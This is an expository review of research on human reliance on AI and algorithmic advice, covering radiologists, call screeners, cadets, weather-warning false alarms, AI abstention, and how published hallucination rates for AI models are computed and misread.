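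In an experiment at Microsoft Research, 577 American adults watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. After seeing a summary of the results, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer then picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth.

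Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = .16).

The bids responded only weakly to the number of errors. If the tool kept up the same success rate, an attempt would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on how many errors it had made. Going from one error to five cuts that value by 44%, but it cut the bids by only 22%. Participants bid less than an attempt was worth, perhaps because they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, but that should have lowered all the bids in roughly the same proportion.

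Such caution can be reasonable after only ten attempts. Suppose someone initially expected a success rate of 70% and gave that belief as much weight as ten observed attempts. They would then expect 80% after seeing one error in ten, and 60% after seeing five. Their bids should differ by 25%, which is close to the actual figure. Average bids also can't show whether people chose to use the tool for the kinds of diagram it had drawn well. Helping people make that choice would be the main use of a record that listed easy and hard tasks separately.

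Errors on one task can also affect how much people rely on the same AI for another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried over part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who finished the picture questions with an estimate of 85% would start travel planning with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished grammar with an estimate of 35%. The researchers randomized the task order, and the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, by itself, also predicted people's starting estimates, so the difference isn't just due to some people being optimistic about AI throughout.

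People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of these estimates from one task to another as irrational. That seems too strict for a general-purpose model, since a system that is good at one task is often good at others. But in their experiment the AI's accuracy was 30% on grammar and 90% on pictures, so a single average of 60% across all three tasks would have been misleading for both.

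### When an AI declines to answer

An AI could avoid some errors by giving no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects reliance on the advice it does give. Their 455 online participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, first alone and then with an AI's help. The AI advised one group on all eight decisions but declined to advise the other group on two of them. All the advice was sound, and nobody learned whether their decisions were good.

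The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice:

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI sometimes withheld advice, this made self-described experts more willing to follow it later and seems to have made other people slightly less willing. Among the experts, it mainly prevented a drop in acceptance. When their own first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those whose AI sometimes withheld advice went from 61% to 67%.

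Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own opinion. Experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise, but the researchers estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. Another possible reason is that when one group's AI declined, the other group's AI recommended a second good option even to people who had already chosen a good one, and such advice could seem pointless. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how often experts had met with disagreement and how much advice they later accepted, but they checked this within a fairly small group.

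The AI withheld advice at random, although the instructions said that it would advise when its input was likely to help. The experiment tests how people react to an AI that appears selective, but doesn't show whether they can learn where an AI is weak by noticing when it withholds advice. An AI that withheld advice on its hardest cases would be more accurate on the rest, so readers of its accuracy record would also need to know how often it had done so.

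### Answers people can check and answers they cannot

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people could score the assistant only if somebody told them the correct answers. After many real decisions, people eventually learn the correct answer, as when a house sells and its owner can compare the price with an estimate. But someone who asks a chat assistant why a historical event happened, or whether to take a job, may never find out whether the answer was right. They must judge the assistant by its answer alone, and wrong answers can be as fluent as right ones.

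Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, studied a case in between, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but that a careful person can solve. Their 450 participants could consult a chat assistant, which gave the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. About half of the participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was right. Among people who consulted the assistant, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

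They may have managed this by solving the puzzles better and not by learning anything about the assistant. Each participant also solved one puzzle without help, which allows a comparison:

| Puzzles answered correctly | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| With the assistant, when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| With the assistant, when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
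| With the assistant, overall | 49.6% | 63.3% |

People with pay and feedback did much better on their own, and having the assistant did not improve their overall score. Its wrong answers still lowered their scores by almost 19 percentage points compared with working alone. Even with pay and feedback, the assistant did not meet the standard for a good AI system that Nave describes in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), which is that it helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong.

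Explanations can help people judge answers that they can't work out for themselves, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the correct ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. With an explanation arguing for the answer, people accepted more of both, 75% and 58%. With arguments on both sides, they accepted 68% and 47%, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so the rise in correct judgments, from 54% with answers alone to 60% with arguments on both sides, could be due to chance.

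Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people decline to answer a question when they have no way to check the answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers deliberately chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so the results show how people treat unreliable advice, not how reliable AI usually is.

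In the first experiment, people said they didn't know the answer to 36% of questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the third experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Some participants in the third experiment gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI slightly less often, and 17% of their answers were correct when it was available. They still answered "I don't know" to only 2% of questions. At those rates they lost more than 6 cents per question on average, while answering "I don't know" every time would have cost them nothing.

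## Radiologists, child-welfare screeners and officer cadets

A radiologist can check an AI's answer by looking at the X-ray, while someone guessing the colour of a uniform in a film can't check it. Professionals also have training, and they may have to answer for a bad decision. This should help them follow an algorithm when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But confidence in their own judgment could also lead them to discount advice from any source, as the national-security professionals did in the 2019 label experiments.

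### Radiologists with an accurate AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history (such as the doctor's notes and lab results), or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

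Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a finding, so most radiologists would have done better by copying it.

The AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and its own by 18%. However, the radiologists' diagnoses were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Patient history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

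The average combines gains and losses that cancel out. The AI helped when it gave a finding a very low probability, and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a finding. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse after seeing an uncertain prediction, so the radiologists must have misused it.

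### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues estimated these mistakes from 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without the AI. Their model describes a radiologist's final opinion in terms of odds (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1):

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner gives the AI's evidence and their own opinion a weight of 1 each (*b* = *d* = 1) and counts only what the AI adds to their own knowledge. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, an estimated 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own opinion. They also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

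To see why the second error matters, suppose one patient in four has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 3. A shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in patients with the condition as in those without. A radiologist who sees the shadow should triple the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Suppose the AI flags an X-ray whenever it detects the same shadow. The flag adds no information, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence triples the odds again and reaches 75%. If that radiologist gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, the odds rise by a factor of 3^0.26, or 1.33, and the estimate is 57%. In this example, underweighting the AI reduces the error from counting the shadow twice.

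The second error can also move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives much higher figures to X-rays with such a shadow, a 40% prediction for this patient is a reason to doubt that they have the condition. Someone who compares it only with the average patient's 25% chance may take it as evidence for the condition. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

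The researchers sorted the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if someone treated the AI's evidence as independent, and then looked at how the AI had actually changed their error, measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
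| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero.

The evidence that radiologists wrongly treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own is stronger than the evidence that they underweight it. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often each finding was present, the weights on the AI and on their own opinion became nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64. The model in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent still fitted best. Underweighting alone also can't explain the harm, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gains something. However, Kovach and colleagues found that people underweighted AI advice both in these data and in their own photograph experiment.

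The radiologists had seen a fairly detailed accuracy record. The instructions included a chart of the AI's accuracy on different conditions, said it had performed at or near expert level in earlier research, and showed its predictions for 50 randomly chosen X-rays. They also had to answer questions about the tool correctly before they could start. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Since everyone received this information, the experiment couldn't measure its effect on reliance. But radiologists can't learn from an accuracy figure for each condition how far the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, which they needed to know to combine the two.

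Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either a radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. For cloudy areas in the lung, they calculate that if missing a diagnosis is very harmful, a radiologist should be involved in about half of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI would decide the rest. This conclusion depends on how radiologists used one image classifier, first described in 2019, and might change with better training or a more accurate AI.

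Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 radiologists across 15 findings. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation. This fits the idea that people need to know their own accuracy to use an adviser well, though the link was not statistically significant under some other ways of measuring it.

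### How much experience protects against wrong advice

Other experiments with doctors have found severe over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists.

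This seems to contradict the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight, but the experiments differed in two important ways. Dratsch and colleagues' participants had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, and then received far more errors than that run suggested. They also saw a single suggested rating, without a probability that could warn them when the AI was unsure.

Experience helped in smaller studies too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked aneurysms that weren't there. When the AI made these false marks, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact figures are uncertain.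 *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

Doctors can do much better than following advice blindly. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 736 case questions between them, first alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They accepted 64.3% of correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and rejected 64.6% of wrong advice when their first answer was right. These rates add up to about 129%, well above the 100% expected from following advice at random.

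Physicians followed the model more, but less selectively, when they judged that a citation supported its advice. They took up 77% of correct advice and resisted 35% of wrong advice, compared with 34% and 92% without such support. The sum of the two rates was therefore lower with support, at 112% rather than 126%. The researchers did not assign supported and unsupported advice at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. Still, citations seem to have persuaded physicians more than they helped them check the answers.

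Scrutinizing advice more effectively may not improve final decisions if the adviser is less accurate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers of mammograms, with a human as the second reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was 80.8% with an AI first reader, compared with 85.0% with a human one.

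### Call screeners with faulty risk scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied real decisions by child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or referred again. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

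A technical fault sometimes fed the tool incorrect data, so workers saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most errors were small, but some changed whether the tool labelled a case mandatory.

Workers responded to the tool by changing which cases they investigated, while the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. But workers did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66% of the cases it showed as mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake.

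Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This evidence from outside the tool supports the workers' decisions to investigate. When scores were too high, workers showed much less sign of correcting them, except in the highest range.

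These results don't prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who ignored the displayed score and judged each case from the call and the county's records would also investigate more of the cases with understated scores. The change in decisions after August 2016 suggests that workers paid some attention to the tool, but it doesn't show how often they recognised a wrong score. Many probably formed an opinion from the other evidence and gave the score limited weight.

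Telling cases apart in this way would still be useful. Workers could see the original records even when the tool had read them incorrectly, and they had learned to make these decisions before it existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new staff who had always worked with a score would do as well. They also point out that predicted risk is only one reason to investigate, so a worker who closes a high-scoring case isn't necessarily relying on the tool too little. The corrected score is also a prediction, so disagreeing with it isn't always a mistake.

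### Cadets and the general public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public group was also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, but gave no accuracy figure.

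The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Accepted wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice when it was given (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

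Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone than the public to follow wrong advice but just as averse to algorithms. The first finding is statistically solid, but its cause is unclear. Cadets did much better in the practice rounds than the public, who did little better than guessing. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public survey also took place in 2022 and the cadet survey in 2025, so the difference can't be attributed to military training alone.

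Kahn and colleagues count participants as rejecting advice if they did not switch to it, which appears to include people who had already given the same answer. The figures for rejecting correct advice therefore don't seem to measure rejection. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The percentages for cadets are out of 516, so almost no rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed could have been excluded.

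A rough calculation suggests that only about 30 of the cadets' 229 supposed rejections would be real, or 6% of all 516 rounds instead of 44%, if two assumptions hold. The first is that the AI was right in half of the rounds, so cadets received correct advice 258 times. The second is that their first answers were right as often as in practice, so they already agreed with the correct advice about 199 times. The public had been less accurate in practice, so their similar total could include many more real rejections.

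Even when people really do reject an AI's advice, the reason may not be algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. Neither group switched significantly less often for an AI than for a human analyst, so there is no sign that they particularly disliked algorithms. Because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, the AI was correct only about half the time, so a cadet who could identify 77% of aircraft alone was right to prefer their own answers.

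Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested. The public group switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' response to the description could reflect their training, but it didn't help them in this experiment because the better-tested adviser was no more accurate.

### Expertise, workload and accountability

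Expertise seems to help most when it gives people a separate way to check the algorithm. The call screeners had the caller's account and the original records, and cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide. Radiologists looking at the same X-ray as the AI had less independent evidence and often misjudged how much new information its prediction added.

The best data from a working hospital system can't show whether a heavy workload makes professionals accept advice without checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots reported by an AI in the first year after the hospitals introduced it, and 12% by the second year. Over the study period, the average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month.

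Radiologists may have learned that the AI's alerts were usually right, or they may have become less careful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they have no independent record of who had a clot and no diagnosis made before the radiologist saw the alert. Patient death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to detect a modest rise in missed or false diagnoses. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's work, so the doubling is a poor measure of how busy they were. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others almost none.

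There is even less evidence on accountability. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change their performance, but a bonus is very different from responsibility for a patient. In Allegheny County, workers' decisions had real consequences for children, and workers needed approval to close a "mandatory" case, yet they closed about a third of such cases. Because only closing a case required approval, a score that was too high was harder to correct than one that was too low. This may partly explain why workers investigated more than half of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory.

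## Records published for everyone: weather warnings and scores for AI models

A record published for everyone can change a decision only if the decision-maker sees it, understands it and acts on it. In most of the experiments that tested an accuracy figure, researchers made sure that people saw it before they decided. In the game-show experiment, for example, telling people an AI's accuracy cut switching to the two weaker AIs by 7 to 8 percentage points. If only one user in ten had read the figure, the average drop across all users would have been less than one point.

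Weather forecasters have the longest experience of giving advice whose failures everyone can see. According to LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, the error in US forecasts of the high temperature three days ahead fell from about 6°F in 1972 to about 3°F four decades later. Yet when Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, 40% of residents did not obey mandatory evacuation orders, although officials had warned of "certain death". Most of them had probably seen the warning, so the problem seems to have arisen after it reached them.

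### Warnings that are mostly false alarms

One possible reason is that people remember earlier false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this idea in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), using an experiment that LeClerc's dissertation describes in detail. They analysed the decisions of 354 students who managed a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Salting was therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

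Most students saw a temperature forecast and a computer aid's advice to salt or not. The aid advised salting above a certain chance of freezing, which differed between groups. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights, so the four versions of the aid performed like this:

| Aid advises salting from | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Expected cost per night of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
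| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $963 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $920 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $963 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,138 |

Students should have followed the best aid every time, even though almost two-thirds of its warnings were wrong. The aid with the fewest false alarms was the most expensive to follow because it missed 11 freezing nights, so anyone choosing by published false-alarm rates would have picked the worst aid.

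Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing each night. The first number in each cell of the next table is for advice alone, and the second is for advice with this probability. The influence score compares students' decisions with those of a control group that had no aid, and a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Aid advises salting from | Trust (1 to 6) | Influence of the advice | Expected cost per night |
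|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.29 / 2.38 | 1.05 / 1.06 | $1,084 / $1,028 |
| 20% | 2.42 / 2.83 | 1.11 / 1.20 | $1,050 / $991 |
| 30% | 2.69 / 2.77 | 1.10 / 1.23 | $1,033 / $994 |
| 40% | 2.57 / 2.94 | 0.99 / 1.00 | $1,042 / $997 |

Students followed the aid with the most false alarms significantly less than the two aids with intermediate false-alarm rates. That could be a cry-wolf effect, but this aid also advised salting on 56 of 60 nights, so students may have concluded that its advice gave them almost no information. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

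Adding the probability helped more. With the 20% aid, it significantly improved decisions and compliance. It also raised trust by 0.4 points, though the increase could be due to chance (p = .09). The control group's decisions cost $1,084 a night, and always following the advice would have saved $164 of that. Students with advice alone saved about a fifth of the $164, and students who also saw the probability saved more than half. Students with advice alone still did worse than if they had salted every night, which would have cost $1,000.

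A probability changes what a false alarm means. If the aid advises salting at a 25% chance of freezing, the road should stay above freezing on three out of four such nights, so a mild night is not evidence that the aid was wrong. The probability varies from night to night, so it works more like the confidence scores in the speed-dating experiments than an overall accuracy figure.

The comparison between the two remedies is not quite fair. False alarms fell by only four percentage points, and they fell because the aid missed more freezing nights, not because it forecast better. No group saw the probability without the advice, so some students may have used the probability to decide for themselves when to salt and only appeared to follow the aid. In another of LeClerc's experiments, when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%, students who saw the probability salted less than those who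 saw only a temperature, even though salting was worth its cost.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, proposed that forecasters could do more good by considering people's intolerance of false alarms when choosing the warning threshold. In the road-salting task, if a share *q* of people obeyed the aid and the rest behaved like the control group, the average saving would be $164 × *q* with the 20% threshold and $121 × *q* with the 30% threshold. Raising the threshold would therefore save more money only if it increased *q* by at least about 35%. In the experiment, the influence of the advice barely changed (1.11 against 1.10), although average costs fell slightly.

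Students' trust also poorly reflected the quality of the advice. Across both formats, they trusted the 40% aid most, but following it would have cost more than having no aid. Their decisions were more sensible than their ratings, because its advice influenced them less than the advice of the two better aids did.

Evidence from real emergencies is mixed. LeClerc cites research in which residents gave earlier false alarms as a reason for staying put in a hurricane, and other research suggesting that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will do so again. In Carnation, Washington, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the town's alarm sounded, but nobody joined him, according to Nautilus. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Residents at least noticed the alarm, whereas a published accuracy record could fail much earlier because people may not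 see it.

### What a 59% hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each of them. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's benchmark page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A reader could easily conclude that Astra gets most questions wrong and Argon almost none. But the rate leaves out every question that the model answers correctly:

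hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions the model declined)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. If a model gets 65 out of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it answers about 21 of the other 35 wrongly, so its overall error rate is about 21%. The test uses difficult factual questions, and Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, so a model should make fewer mistakes on everyday questions.

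The rate can go up when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 40), or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50%, though it makes no more mistakes than before. A model that declined every question would have the best possible rate, 0%. In an earlier version of the benchmark page, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

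The benchmark page has enough figures to work out what two leading models did. It also gives a net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, and only one combination of right and wrong answers fits both:

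| Out of 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partly right or declined | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |

The last row is the most useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, because anyone reading an answer already knows the model didn't decline. By that measure, Fable's answers are about three times as likely to be wrong as Carbon's, although Fable's hallucination rate is about six times as high.

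Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. For someone who accepts every answer, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. A person looking for ideas to check might prefer Fable, while someone looking up a drug dose should want Carbon, which declines to answer more often. A single published score can't rank the models correctly for both people.

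### Reading the wrong number

News coverage of the figures can also mislead readers. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Artificial Analysis lists hallucination rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon, so Voss may have confused the two models. The quoted wording is nearly accurate by coincidence, because Carbon answers about 4.6% of all questions wrongly. The headline of Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, describes Carbon as the least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate is lower.

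Companies also publish their own hallucination rates, which can change quickly. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, which preceded GPT-6.2 Astra. The post gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of the models' performance. A reader could have seen a "hallucination rate" of 2% for one Astra model in September and 59% for its successor in November, although the two figures come from different tests and measure different things.

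Many readers will look only at an overall ranking, where the hallucination rate has little weight. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, so the 55-point gap in hallucination rate between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon accounts for less than three points in the index. Astra ranked second overall in November.

People may also draw the wrong lessons from results they understand. A study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans, so they read too much into its failures on tasks people find easy and its successes on tasks they find hard. A high score in advanced physics could make readers too confident that a model will handle simple requests. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets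 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

### From the score to the choice

An accuracy record can inform or mislead only people who look at it. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) give examples from their own work in *Healthy skepticism in AI*. One of their research groups began using an AI tool that outlines cells in microscope images because it did what they needed, without checking how well it had been validated. Several organisations wanted to use another of the group's tools months before its validation was complete. Doctors also trusted a medical model's predictions in cases where its developers knew that some were wrong.

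These are experts, who should be better than most people at finding and reading a validation study. But the evidence is a handful of anecdotes in an opinion article, and one suggests the opposite. The team's clinicians believe that doctors around the world trust its cancer models because researchers have tested them at several international centres. If so, a good record did influence people, perhaps more through its reputation than its figures. Another group saw physicians rely on a tool for analysing colon images that had been tested on three scanners. The physicians may have known that the tool had a test record, but they probably didn't know how little the test images varied.

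Users may also ignore information they are shown. The medical model came with a gallery of similar past patients, which could help a doctor judge a prediction. The people who had helped build the model liked the gallery, but other users ignored it.

There is even less evidence about the last step. Artificial Analysis reports models' scores but not how readers responded to them, so it is unclear whether a 59% hallucination rate made anyone choose another model or check an answer more carefully. Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite its high ranking, which suggests that users form their own opinions. But their complaints were mainly about how the model handles requests, and they may never have seen the hallucination rate. A direct test would show the rate to a random half of users when they pick a model, then record which model all users choose and which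 answers they accept.

ForecastBench and the forecasting site Metaculus publicly score AI systems on questions about future events, so anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. As with published weather records, the rankings show who forecast well, but not whether an official or a company with a decision to make consulted the rankings or relied more on the better forecaster as a result.

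A public score might help users who never see it if it changes what developers build. When it launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers encourage companies to build models that guess. At that time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. A year later, the leading models had net scores of around 50, meaning they gave far more right answers than wrong ones. The test may have contributed to this, but models also became more knowledgeable in general, so the scores alone don't show whether the test helped.

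### When one system's failure counts against the others

Publishing errors could hurt a company whose competitors don't publish theirs. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on a related problem, whether people judge other algorithms by one algorithm's error. In one experiment, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 to 32 hours a week because of a wrong calculation. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

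On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the second algorithm and 4.84 for the second person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). Longoni and colleagues conclude that people generalise failures more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another, because they think algorithms are all alike.

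Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, so the ratings don't show how much the failure changed their expectations. Participants might have thought algorithms worse at calculating benefits before they read anything. The best evidence against this comes from an experiment in which some people also read that the states' algorithms had little in common and were built by different contractors. Their average rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 without this information, and was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person. People's expectations of the second algorithm therefore seem to depend partly on how similar they believe it is to the one that failed.

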